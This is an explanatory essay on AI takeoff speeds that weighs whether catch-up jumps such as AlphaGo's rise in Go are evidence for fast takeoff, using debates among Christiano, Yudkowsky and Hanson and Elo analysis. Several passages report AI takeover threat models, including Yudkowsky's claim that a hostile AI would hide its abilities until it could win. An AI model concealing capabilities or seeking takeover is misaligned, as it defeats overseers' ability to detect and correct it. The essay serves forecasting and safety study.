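# Whether catch-up jumps in lagging AI domains are evidence for a fast takeoff

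## What is the disagreement about?

At the start of 2015, no computer program had come close to beating a professional at the board game Go. By October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had programs so much stronger than the best human players that it rarely tested them against humans any more. It had built these programs largely from existing neural-network techniques.

People who study the future of AI interpret this leap in two ways. Some think that if skill at Go can go from mediocre to superhuman in two years, AI in general might do something similar, and the world would get very little warning. Others think the leap mostly made up for a past lack of effort. They argue that few people had seriously tried modern methods on Go, so many easy improvements remained, and that this tells us little about general-purpose AI, where companies spend enormous sums and make such improvements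 as soon as they can find them. People had the same argument again about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Scott Alexander explains why the dispute matters in a 2022 essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If AI becomes powerful gradually, people can test systems slightly below human level, see how they misbehave, and win governments' support before the situation becomes desperate. If it becomes powerful suddenly, researchers must finish the safety work in advance, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first powerful system may control everything that follows.

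### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length. In a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological progress, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But people don't agree on when a takeoff starts or ends. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notes that the classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can do) to superintelligence, and that both terms are hard to define. Cotra prefers to look at effects in the physical world, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took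 over all their intellectual work.

Another approach distinguishes takeoffs by how much weaker AI systems have changed the world beforehand. In a fast takeoff, the change is so abrupt that weaker systems have had little effect, whereas in a slow takeoff they have already changed the world a great deal. The term "slow" can mislead, because such a takeoff can still be over within a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

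Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, turned this idea into a test in 2018, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Christiano claims that takeoff will be slow in this sense, with several years of growth far above today's rate before output first doubles in a single year.

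A worked example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the test. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent. In the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, so the total roughly doubled, and ordinary human growth is enough to complete the doubling. Takeoff therefore just barely counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. Over the preceding four years, the economy has grown by about half, plus whatever humans added, so takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

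AI Impacts looked for precedents for such abrupt growth in one long series of estimates of world output. It found two, both around the time farming began, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The figures are mostly guesses about ancient population, and Christiano expects later revisions to make the jumps look less abrupt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a fast takeoff since the 2000s, has a more basic objection, which is that the scenario he fears would never show up in output figures. Responding to Christiano's essay in 2021, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. (If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.) Alexander's essay reports two of his reasons. The first is that regulators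 can keep useful but imperfect systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, while a dangerous AI can act without their approval. The second is that an AI that means harm has a motive to hide its abilities until it can win, so the economy would look ordinary until then.

The objection is fair, since output depends on how quickly people adopt a technology as well as on how good it is. A completed four-year doubling of output would still count heavily against Yudkowsky while there was time to act on the news, but ordinary growth fits both views until very late, and if he is right, nobody will survive to check the result. This is one reason both sides keep going back to smaller, finished episodes such as Go.

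### Jumps, speed and dates

The general frontier is the level that the best general-purpose AI methods and models have reached at a given time. A lagging domain is a field where AI performs well below what those methods would allow if somebody applied them there. A catch-up jump is a sudden rise in performance that happens when somebody does apply them.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts proposed measuring a jump by how far an advance lands above the past trend in performance, expressed as the number of years it would have taken to make the same gain at the old rate. A large enough gain counts as a discontinuity. The group's example is computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs climbed fairly steadily until 2007, then rose in one step by a bit more than five years' worth of earlier progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem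 to be rare across technology; AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote the page.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress takes judgment about how to draw the old trend, as AI Impacts admits. The group excludes measures that start from zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world, because any first step would then equal infinitely many years of progress. The unit also makes advances look larger in fields that had been improving slowly. A gain of 200 rating points counts as four years of progress if programs had been improving by 50 points a year, and twenty years if they had been improving by 10. So a field that few people worked on can show an enormous jump, in years, from an advance that would look modest in a busier one.

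A discontinuity in this sense is a break in a trend, which people often confuse with a high rate of progress. World output over the last ten thousand years roughly follows a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such a curve "continuous, but fast". The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but it fits the trend. AI Impacts likewise points out that AI that speeds up its own improvement would not strictly produce a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it could feel like one to people living through it. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points beside it, but you still would not want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson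 that does not need a break in the trend. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

An early date for AGI also doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect AGI very soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Forecasts often combine the date and the speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published in late November, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than even odds that an intelligence explosion will produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 percent. Those numbers alone don't show how much of the gap is about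 when the process starts and how much is about how quickly it runs.

Date and speed are linked in one case. If superintelligence is only two or three years off, takeoff will probably count as fast by Christiano's test, however smoothly the technology improved, because there is no time left for a complete four-year doubling. Christiano accepted something close to this in 2021, when he said that a transition within ten years would be very fast, perhaps taking about a year and very likely more than two months, though still much more gradual than Yudkowsky imagines.

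A catch-up jump is a break in the trend of a single domain. Drawing a conclusion about takeoff from such a jump requires a further argument, which the two camps have been working on for most of two decades.

### From the 2008 debate to the present

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades or longer, with no single moment of arrival. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself, use each improvement to make the next, and leave everybody else behind. He called this "FOOM", and by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). His argument rested mostly on self-improvement and little on jumps in particular fields.

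Go changed that by making a catch-up jump evidence in the takeoff debate. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and stronger successor to its first Go program. Yudkowsky responded in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. In two years, Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them. People had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, and no program had rewritten itself. Yudkowsky concluded that a very rapid gain in capability does not even require self-improvement.

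Christiano replied to the fast-takeoff camp a few months later in *Takeoff speeds* (February 24, 2018). Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that this slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect on the world. Christiano thinks this pattern has an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

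The counterexample that Christiano takes most seriously is our own species. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science or industry, so a small change in brain design seems to have had enormous effects. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Progress can be very uneven on a measure that nobody is trying to improve, whereas AI developers will be trying hard to make their systems useful. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump overnight, but only because of the earlier oversight. Those who play down the jump in Go make much the same argument about it.

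Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length online in late 2021. Yudkowsky attacked the second premise. He said AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing little innovation relative to earlier AI, so having most of the ingredients does not mean having most of the effect. Similarly, he said, nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also cited AlphaFold, the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. Christiano cited ships, computers, chess engines and world output, all of which had improved fairly smoothly. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and doubts that it can settle much, since with enough analogies to choose from, one can support any answer. It seems more promising to find out why a few of the jumps happened and whether the same causes apply at the general frontier.

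Christiano never claimed that a slow takeoff would be safe or that it was certain. In the 2021 discussions he gave a probability of about 30 percent to a fast takeoff by his own test, the same figure he had given in 2018, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of scenario Yudkowsky has in mind.

He now sounds much more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. By "takeover" Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military, which could happen after either kind of takeoff. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports his estimate that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip".

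Christiano told Patel (2026) in an interview later that month, *Paul Christiano*, that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He sees AI companies' automation of their own research as the main short-term danger. He also sees "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth, according to the excerpts in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

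World output is nowhere near doubling every four years. If superintelligence arrived within twelve months and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast by the definition Christiano gave in 2018 when expressing his doubts about fast takeoff.

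## What causes a jump, and when would it be evidence about takeoff?

People explain catch-up jumps in two ways. The neglect explanation is that too few people work in the domain. They keep refining their old methods while better ones are developed elsewhere, so whoever finally brings in the newer methods gets all the accumulated easy gains at once. The threshold explanation is that the technology needs many parts before it can do anything impressive, so adding the last part produces most of the effect, no matter how many people have been looking for it.

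Heavy spending should therefore keep jumps at the general frontier small if neglect causes them, but it offers no protection if thresholds do.

### How each mechanism works

Both explanations came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff online. Christiano said it is easier to improve things people haven't spent much money on. In his view, a leap like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes the record in a field from an individual programmer, and even then it is worth only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky compared a future breakthrough to an AI system that starts working only once somebody tells its builders the right training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it rarely happens to the best projects in a field, because they have already found the easy gains.

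Steady progress in a crowded domain depends on fairly steady growth in spending, because a sudden increase in effort can cause a jump. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it becomes transformative, but said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later, far more capable one may still do nothing of interest. Nuclear chain reactions have a similar threshold. Each generation of neutrons releases the next, and the average number of new neutrons per old one determines whether the population grows or dies out. At an average of 0.999, the population shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. Yet the two piles of uranium are nearly identical,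 and their construction would look like steady progress. Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate AI that improves itself, but any process that feeds on its own output can have such a tipping point.

AI Impacts argues on economic grounds that heavy effort smooths out even real thresholds. Suppose that guns would be a hundred times more useful if their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, and that today's guns manage 100. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on making the faster gun. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the new gun costs so much that buyers get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that their gain in energy per unit of weight equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but finds no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence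 on cost is weak.

The argument requires manufacturers to know roughly where the threshold is. Yudkowsky worries about a last part whose importance nobody recognises until it is in place, so nobody will spend heavily on it in advance.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The gap between chimpanzees and humans is also the main evidence for a threshold in intelligence. The two lines separated only a few million years ago, which left time for rather few genetic changes. Yet human brains, which natural selection shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, can also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky infers that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a large gain in many fields at once.

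*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this argument, quotes Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Christiano adds that evolution can't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. He also says that selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, although groups gain enormously from accumulating knowledge. On this reading, the human leap was a catch-up jump in abilities that evolution had not been selecting for.

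If Christiano is right, simple changes to chimpanzees should have made them much better at accumulating culture. The essay gives this even odds. One reason for doubt is that culture may itself have a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 percent, it lasts about twenty. A modest gain in memory or social skill could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The essay puts 45 percent on a lack of direct selection as the main reason other animals have no advanced culture, which would support Christiano. It puts the other 55 percent on culture being of little use to animals without enough of the other skills, or too complex for them to acquire, either of which would support abrupt progress in AI.

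Christiano's argument also depends on AI developers not overlooking the kind of improvement that evolution missed. The essay gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. People also no longer design most of what an AI system does. They train it on tasks they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, as they did with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers may therefore not train an ability directly even if everybody wants it, much as evolution did not select directly for culture in chimpanzees.

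Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), objects to comparing AI progress with human evolution. Until humans began to pass their knowledge on, most of what an animal learned in its lifetime was lost when it died. Pope argues that this bottleneck was specific to evolution, so its removal gives little reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that evolution's aims don't change what is possible, and that a few genes added to an ape did produce a general thinker. This seems correct, and it is good evidence that some small design changes produce large gains in ability. It is much weaker evidence that well-funded developers will reach such a change before they find a more gradual route to many of the same abilities.

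### How two smooth methods can produce a jump

Performance in a domain can jump without sudden progress in the technology. Suppose an old method scores 100 on a test and gains 5 points a year, while a new method starts at 20 and improves by 40 percent a year.

| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 115 | 55 |
| 5 | 125 | 108 |
| 6 | 130 | 151 |
| 8 | 140 | 295 |
| 9 | 145 | 413 |

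Both methods improve smoothly throughout, but the size of the jump in the record depends on when people switch to the new one. If they switch as soon as it is better, the record rises from 125 in year 5 to about 151 in year 6, a gain that would have taken about five years at the old rate. If nobody imports the new method until year 9, the record rises from 140 to about 413 in one step, which is about 55 years of progress at the old rate. Waiting another three years would increase the jump to about 196 years of progress.

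AI Impacts also subtracts the time between the two records, so it would score the jumps at about 4 and 54 years. It counts only jumps of at least ten years as substantial, so the 4-year jump from prompt adoption would not qualify.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar jump in travel across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were so much faster that the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this flight put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of the trend.

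This delay was mainly due to a threshold in range, since aeroplanes couldn't make the crossing until they could fly far enough. Neglect doesn't explain it, because aeroplanes were improving quickly and a newspaper was offering a large prize for the crossing, though the First World War put the contest on hold. The arithmetic of a jump is the same whether neglect or a threshold kept the better method out, so the size of the jump can't be used to tell which was responsible. That requires looking at what people in the field were doing beforehand.

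Christiano thinks that long delays are unlikely in large fields. New methods usually start out worse than old ones, but where a lot of money is at stake, investors notice when a method is improving quickly and fund it well before it takes the lead. He thinks this was true of solar power, digital computers and deep learning. In a small field, people may ignore a new method until it is ahead. He also allows that a company could surprise outsiders by working privately for a long time and then announcing its results, so that its steady progress looks to them like a jump.

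Critics reply that someone may discover the faster way of improving late, after the field has become large. A method that is still behind also attracts less money, which leaves more room for rapid gains once people switch to it. One critic points to the motor car, which had little effect on the horse trade for years and then replaced it. Christiano answers that many bad cars came before good ones, so anyone could have watched them improve. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises the possibility that new ideas in AI work by making better use of computing power. If so, the same idea brings a larger jump the later someone has it, because there is more computing power to use.

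Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes what a very late discovery might look like. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the one in the human brain, and doubts that today's language models will ever get there. Once this kind of AI can do anything impressive, he thinks, superintelligence might be no more than about 30 person-years of research away, and he would be surprised if it took longer than two years. Investors would have almost no time to react. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, and lists wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin among the few exceptions. His strongest evidence is the brain, which proves that some algorithm can learn everything people can learn. But the brain doesn't show how long such an algorithm would remain feeble after researchers found it, and Christiano's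 argument depends on the length of that period.

### Weighing a jump with Bayes' rule

A jump supports fast takeoff only if it is more likely in a world that is heading for a fast takeoff than in one that is heading for a slow takeoff. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds after the jump = odds before it × (chance of the jump if takeoff will be fast ÷ chance of the jump if takeoff will be slow)

Suppose someone starts with Christiano's 30 percent probability of fast takeoff, or odds of 3 to 7. The chances of a jump in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

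| Where the jump happens | Chance if takeoff will be fast | Chance if takeoff will be slow | Ratio | Probability of fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected domain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Crowded domain | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% |

In the neglected domain, a jump is not very surprising whether takeoff will be fast or slow, so it barely changes the odds of a fast takeoff, which rise from 3:7 (30 percent) to 3.6:7 (34 percent). In the crowded domain, a jump is fairly unlikely even if takeoff will be fast, but it is six times less likely if takeoff will be slow, so the odds rise to 18:7 (72 percent). Somebody who disagrees with these conclusions can say which of the four probabilities is wrong.

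Smooth progress is also evidence. With the same figures, a crowded domain without a jump lowers the probability from 30 to 24 percent, and about six such domains cancel out one jump if they are independent of one another. A list of famous jumps is therefore misleading unless it comes with a count of the crowded domains without jumps.

It can be hard to say whether a domain was crowded, partly because the boundaries between fields are unclear. Suppose someone initially thought a domain was equally likely to be neglected or crowded. After a jump there, their probability of fast takeoff should be 41 percent. This is much closer to the 34 percent for a neglected domain than to the 72 percent for a crowded one, because jumps are more common in neglected domains, and so the jump is itself a reason to think this one was neglected.

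The calculation also applies to only part of what people mean by a fast takeoff. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on a term from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, distinguishes between a sudden jump, from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones, and an "explosive aftermath" once such systems exist. Catch-up jumps are possible precedents for sudden emergence, but they are much less relevant to the aftermath, which self-improvement could make explosive even if no domain had ever jumped before.

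### How often do technologies jump?

On its page about discontinuities around AGI, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps across all technologies "extremely low". It reviewed several arguments for expecting a higher rate in AI, including one based on human evolution, and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

The group later finished a larger historical survey of 38 trends. Grace reports that ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. Each trend had only about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any given year, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had previously thought.

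These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that it suspected of containing jumps. It found a large, clear jump in 32 percent of them and treats that as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* is a separate attempt to estimate the base rate. In a discussion of it, a researcher from the survey compared the two projects' results. The survey had covered seven of the technologies that the other project classed as plausible cases, and had found large jumps in three. But some of these were broad categories containing many technologies, most of which may never have jumped.

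The survey doesn't settle whether effort prevents jumps, which Grace lists as an open question. The neglect explanation gets slight support from the 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. People often care less about such features than about a product's overall performance. Nuclear weapons could support either explanation. They need a critical mass of material, which is a threshold, but they also came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more.

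Some people had told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, was a discontinuity in the ability to play different games with a single system. AI Impacts had not checked whether this was true, or whether anybody had been working to improve that ability. If AlphaZero was a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve, the group would consider further jumps around AGI more likely. It would also take the popular expectation of such jumps more seriously, even if nobody had yet found a good argument for it. AI Impacts doubts that AlphaZero would raise the odds by much if it were the only jump among many areas of recent AI progress.

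## How large was the jump in Go, and had the game been neglected?

Christiano estimates that DeepMind advanced computer Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, which is the minimum for what AI Impacts calls a substantial jump. DeepMind also devoted far more people and computing power to the game than anyone had before, and used methods that researchers had developed for other purposes.

### How the programs play

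A Go player can have up to 361 possible moves, and a game can last 300 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who recently rebuilt AlphaGo, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that earlier programs relied on random sampling. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick games from the current position to the end, counts how often each move leads to a win, and tries the more successful moves more often in later games.

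The first AlphaGo, in 2015, added two neural networks to this search. The policy network gives a probability for each possible move, so the search can skip most of them. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search depends less on playing games out to the end. At each step, the program picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus grows with the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the program tries it. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through games against itself.

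*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program with fewer parts than AlphaGo. It uses one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner, and it doesn't evaluate positions by playing quick games to the end. It learns without any human games, starting with random moves. In each position, the search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the researchers train the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After 36 hours of training, the program was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0.

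Two months later DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applies the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. According to *Truth From Zero?* (2017), it can learn any two-player strategy game from the rules, given plenty of hardware.

### Christiano's estimate

Elo ratings measure playing strength by predicting results:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A player with a 200-point lead should win about 76 percent of games, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent.

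Christiano worked out the size of the jump in September 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AI forecasting online. He thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate. It had taken about five years, so Go was 11 years ahead of schedule. (Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the ratings are AlphaGo Zero's.)

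He then lowered the estimate to 7 to 9 years, because at least two of the years came from using more hardware during games and because ratings based on games between related programs tend to exaggerate the differences between them. Earlier in the same conversation he had guessed five or six years. In a later edit he gave ten as his best overall guess, without explaining the change.

Those first guesses were in stones, and Yudkowsky objected to the unit. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one stone roughly makes up for one amateur rank. Christiano said programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Yudkowsky asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He suspected that somebody had searched for a unit that made the past look predictable, and pointed out that professional ranks might be close together in stones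 but far apart in Elo. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, 230 points in DeepMind's conversion, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about Elo. The change of unit makes little difference, since Christiano's final figure is in Elo and is larger than his estimate in stones.

### Checking the figures

Silver and colleagues published ratings for four versions of the program. The table compares them with Christiano's trend, which starts in late 2012 at a rating of about 1,985, as his gap of 3,200 points implies.

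| Version | Date | Rating | Years of progress since 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, the European champion) | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.8 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3,739 | 8.8 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60 online games against top players) | January 2017 | 4,858 | 14.4 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16.0 | 11 |

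Christiano considers the first AlphaGo close to trend because it was four or five stones stronger than programs from about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from hardware. The table gives his view slightly less support, since it puts that version three years ahead of trend, or a bit under two after subtracting one stone for hardware.

The jump was also less sudden than its total size suggests. AI Impacts scores each record against the previous one. By that method, the largest step in the table is from Lee to Master, a gain of 1,119 points in ten months, or about five years ahead of trend, and no single version is close to ten years ahead. A wiki page, *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, raises the question of whether ability at Go jumped even within DeepMind. These ratings look more like a very steep climb over two years than a sudden jump, though DeepMind may have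 had sudden gains between the versions it rated.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the old trend. If programs had been gaining 230 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would be about 9 years ahead of it, and if they had been gaining 150, about 16. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that progress had slowed in the few years before AlphaGo, which would make the jump larger.

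Christiano's worry about inflated ratings is also reasonable. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those matches link only the two earlier versions to human players. A program that wins 95 percent of its games has about a 5 percent chance of winning sixty in a row, so Master's streak of sixty wins is good evidence for a lead of about 500 points over its opponents, but not for much more. Brundage puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500, so if Master's opponents were about as strong, their games support a rating of about 4,000. The other 850 or so points, more than four years of progress at the old rate, depend on games between programs.

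So Christiano's ten years is plausible but uncertain by several years in both directions.

### How much effort went into Go

The first Go program dates from 1968, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, and took another thirty years to overtake the best players. But the work was on a small scale. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano said that DeepMind could make so much progress because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go".

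Brundage's analysis, which he wrote between the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, supports this. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, more than any earlier Go program he knew of had. Facebook had one or two on its program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and only Facebook's definitely used GPUs, up to 64.

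DeepMind had also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and a single GPU, rated around 2,200, only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The largest rated well over 3,000. Hardware alone therefore added at least 800 points, or four years of progress at the old rate, so Christiano's allowance of one stone for the first AlphaGo looks too small. Brundage thinks AlphaGo would probably still have been better than its rivals on equal hardware, but not by nearly as much. Nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of that size, so he couldn't say how much.

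Brundage adds that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms but much faster computers, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one jump. Waiting longer to switch to a better method has the same effect.

Training became expensive too. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computing power to train as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. OpenAI attributes this growth mainly to researchers' use of more chips in parallel and willingness to pay for them. Jang estimates that DeepMind spent millions of dollars on research and computing.

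But more hardware during games can't explain the later part of the climb. AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, while Master and Zero each played on one machine with four. Silver and colleagues tested two of the changes to the network separately. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes it practical to train many more layers, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Each change equaled about three years of progress at the old rate.

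DeepMind took the residual design from image recognition, where it was already standard. A large part of the later gain therefore came from bringing a general method into Go, as the neglect explanation predicts. Smaller teams were also starting to benefit from general methods. Brundage reports that Facebook's program rose two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen also improved, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. At Christiano's estimate of one stone a year, one or two people at Facebook made two or three years of progress in a few months.

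### The comparison with chess

If neglect explains the jump in Go, the same methods should have added much less in chess, which people had worked on heavily for decades. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts found no large jump in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018. These ratings, described in its *Historic trends in chess AI*, come from a Swedish list that tests programs on standard hardware. Even the one notable rise, in 2008, came partly from faster computers that the testers introduced at the same time.

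In Go, DeepMind's programs became about 3,000 Elo points stronger than programs from a few years before. The lead was much smaller in chess. AlphaZero learned chess in about a day and then played a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Hardware may explain much of even the 100-point lead. A commenter on Yudkowsky's MIRI essay estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish. If each doubling of speed adds 20 points, that much extra power would have raised Stockfish's rating by about 240 points, more than AlphaZero's lead. The commenter admitted that this calculation is rough. It treats operations on very different chips as equal, and a conventional chess program couldn't make much use of chips designed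 for neural networks.

The comparison supports the neglect explanation, but the games differ in other ways. The same commenter had pointed out earlier that counting pieces is a very fast way to tell a lot about who is ahead in chess, whereas even a crude judgment of a Go position is difficult. Neural networks may therefore have helped more in Go no matter how hard people had worked on the game. The best chess programs also draw most of their games, which limits how far ahead a better program can get.

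Neural networks also took longer to have their full effect on chess. In 2021, Christiano thought the last entry on the Swedish list included only an early version of them, and he wanted to see at least one more entry before judging. Yudkowsky said he would expect the chess trend to rise a bit faster with DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong opinion and didn't remember anyone being surprised by it.

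### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

Yudkowsky returned to his old debate with Hanson after AlphaGo Zero. Hanson had expected progress in AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies. In the essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result, and that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simpler design than before. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

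The three days in which AlphaGo Zero became superhuman, which Yudkowsky emphasizes, were the length of one training run. DeepMind's researchers had needed about two years after the Fan Hui match to arrive at the method. To explain why nobody else could build the same program, Yudkowsky suggests that Google had chips others couldn't buy, or that DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. Either would fit the neglect explanation quite well.

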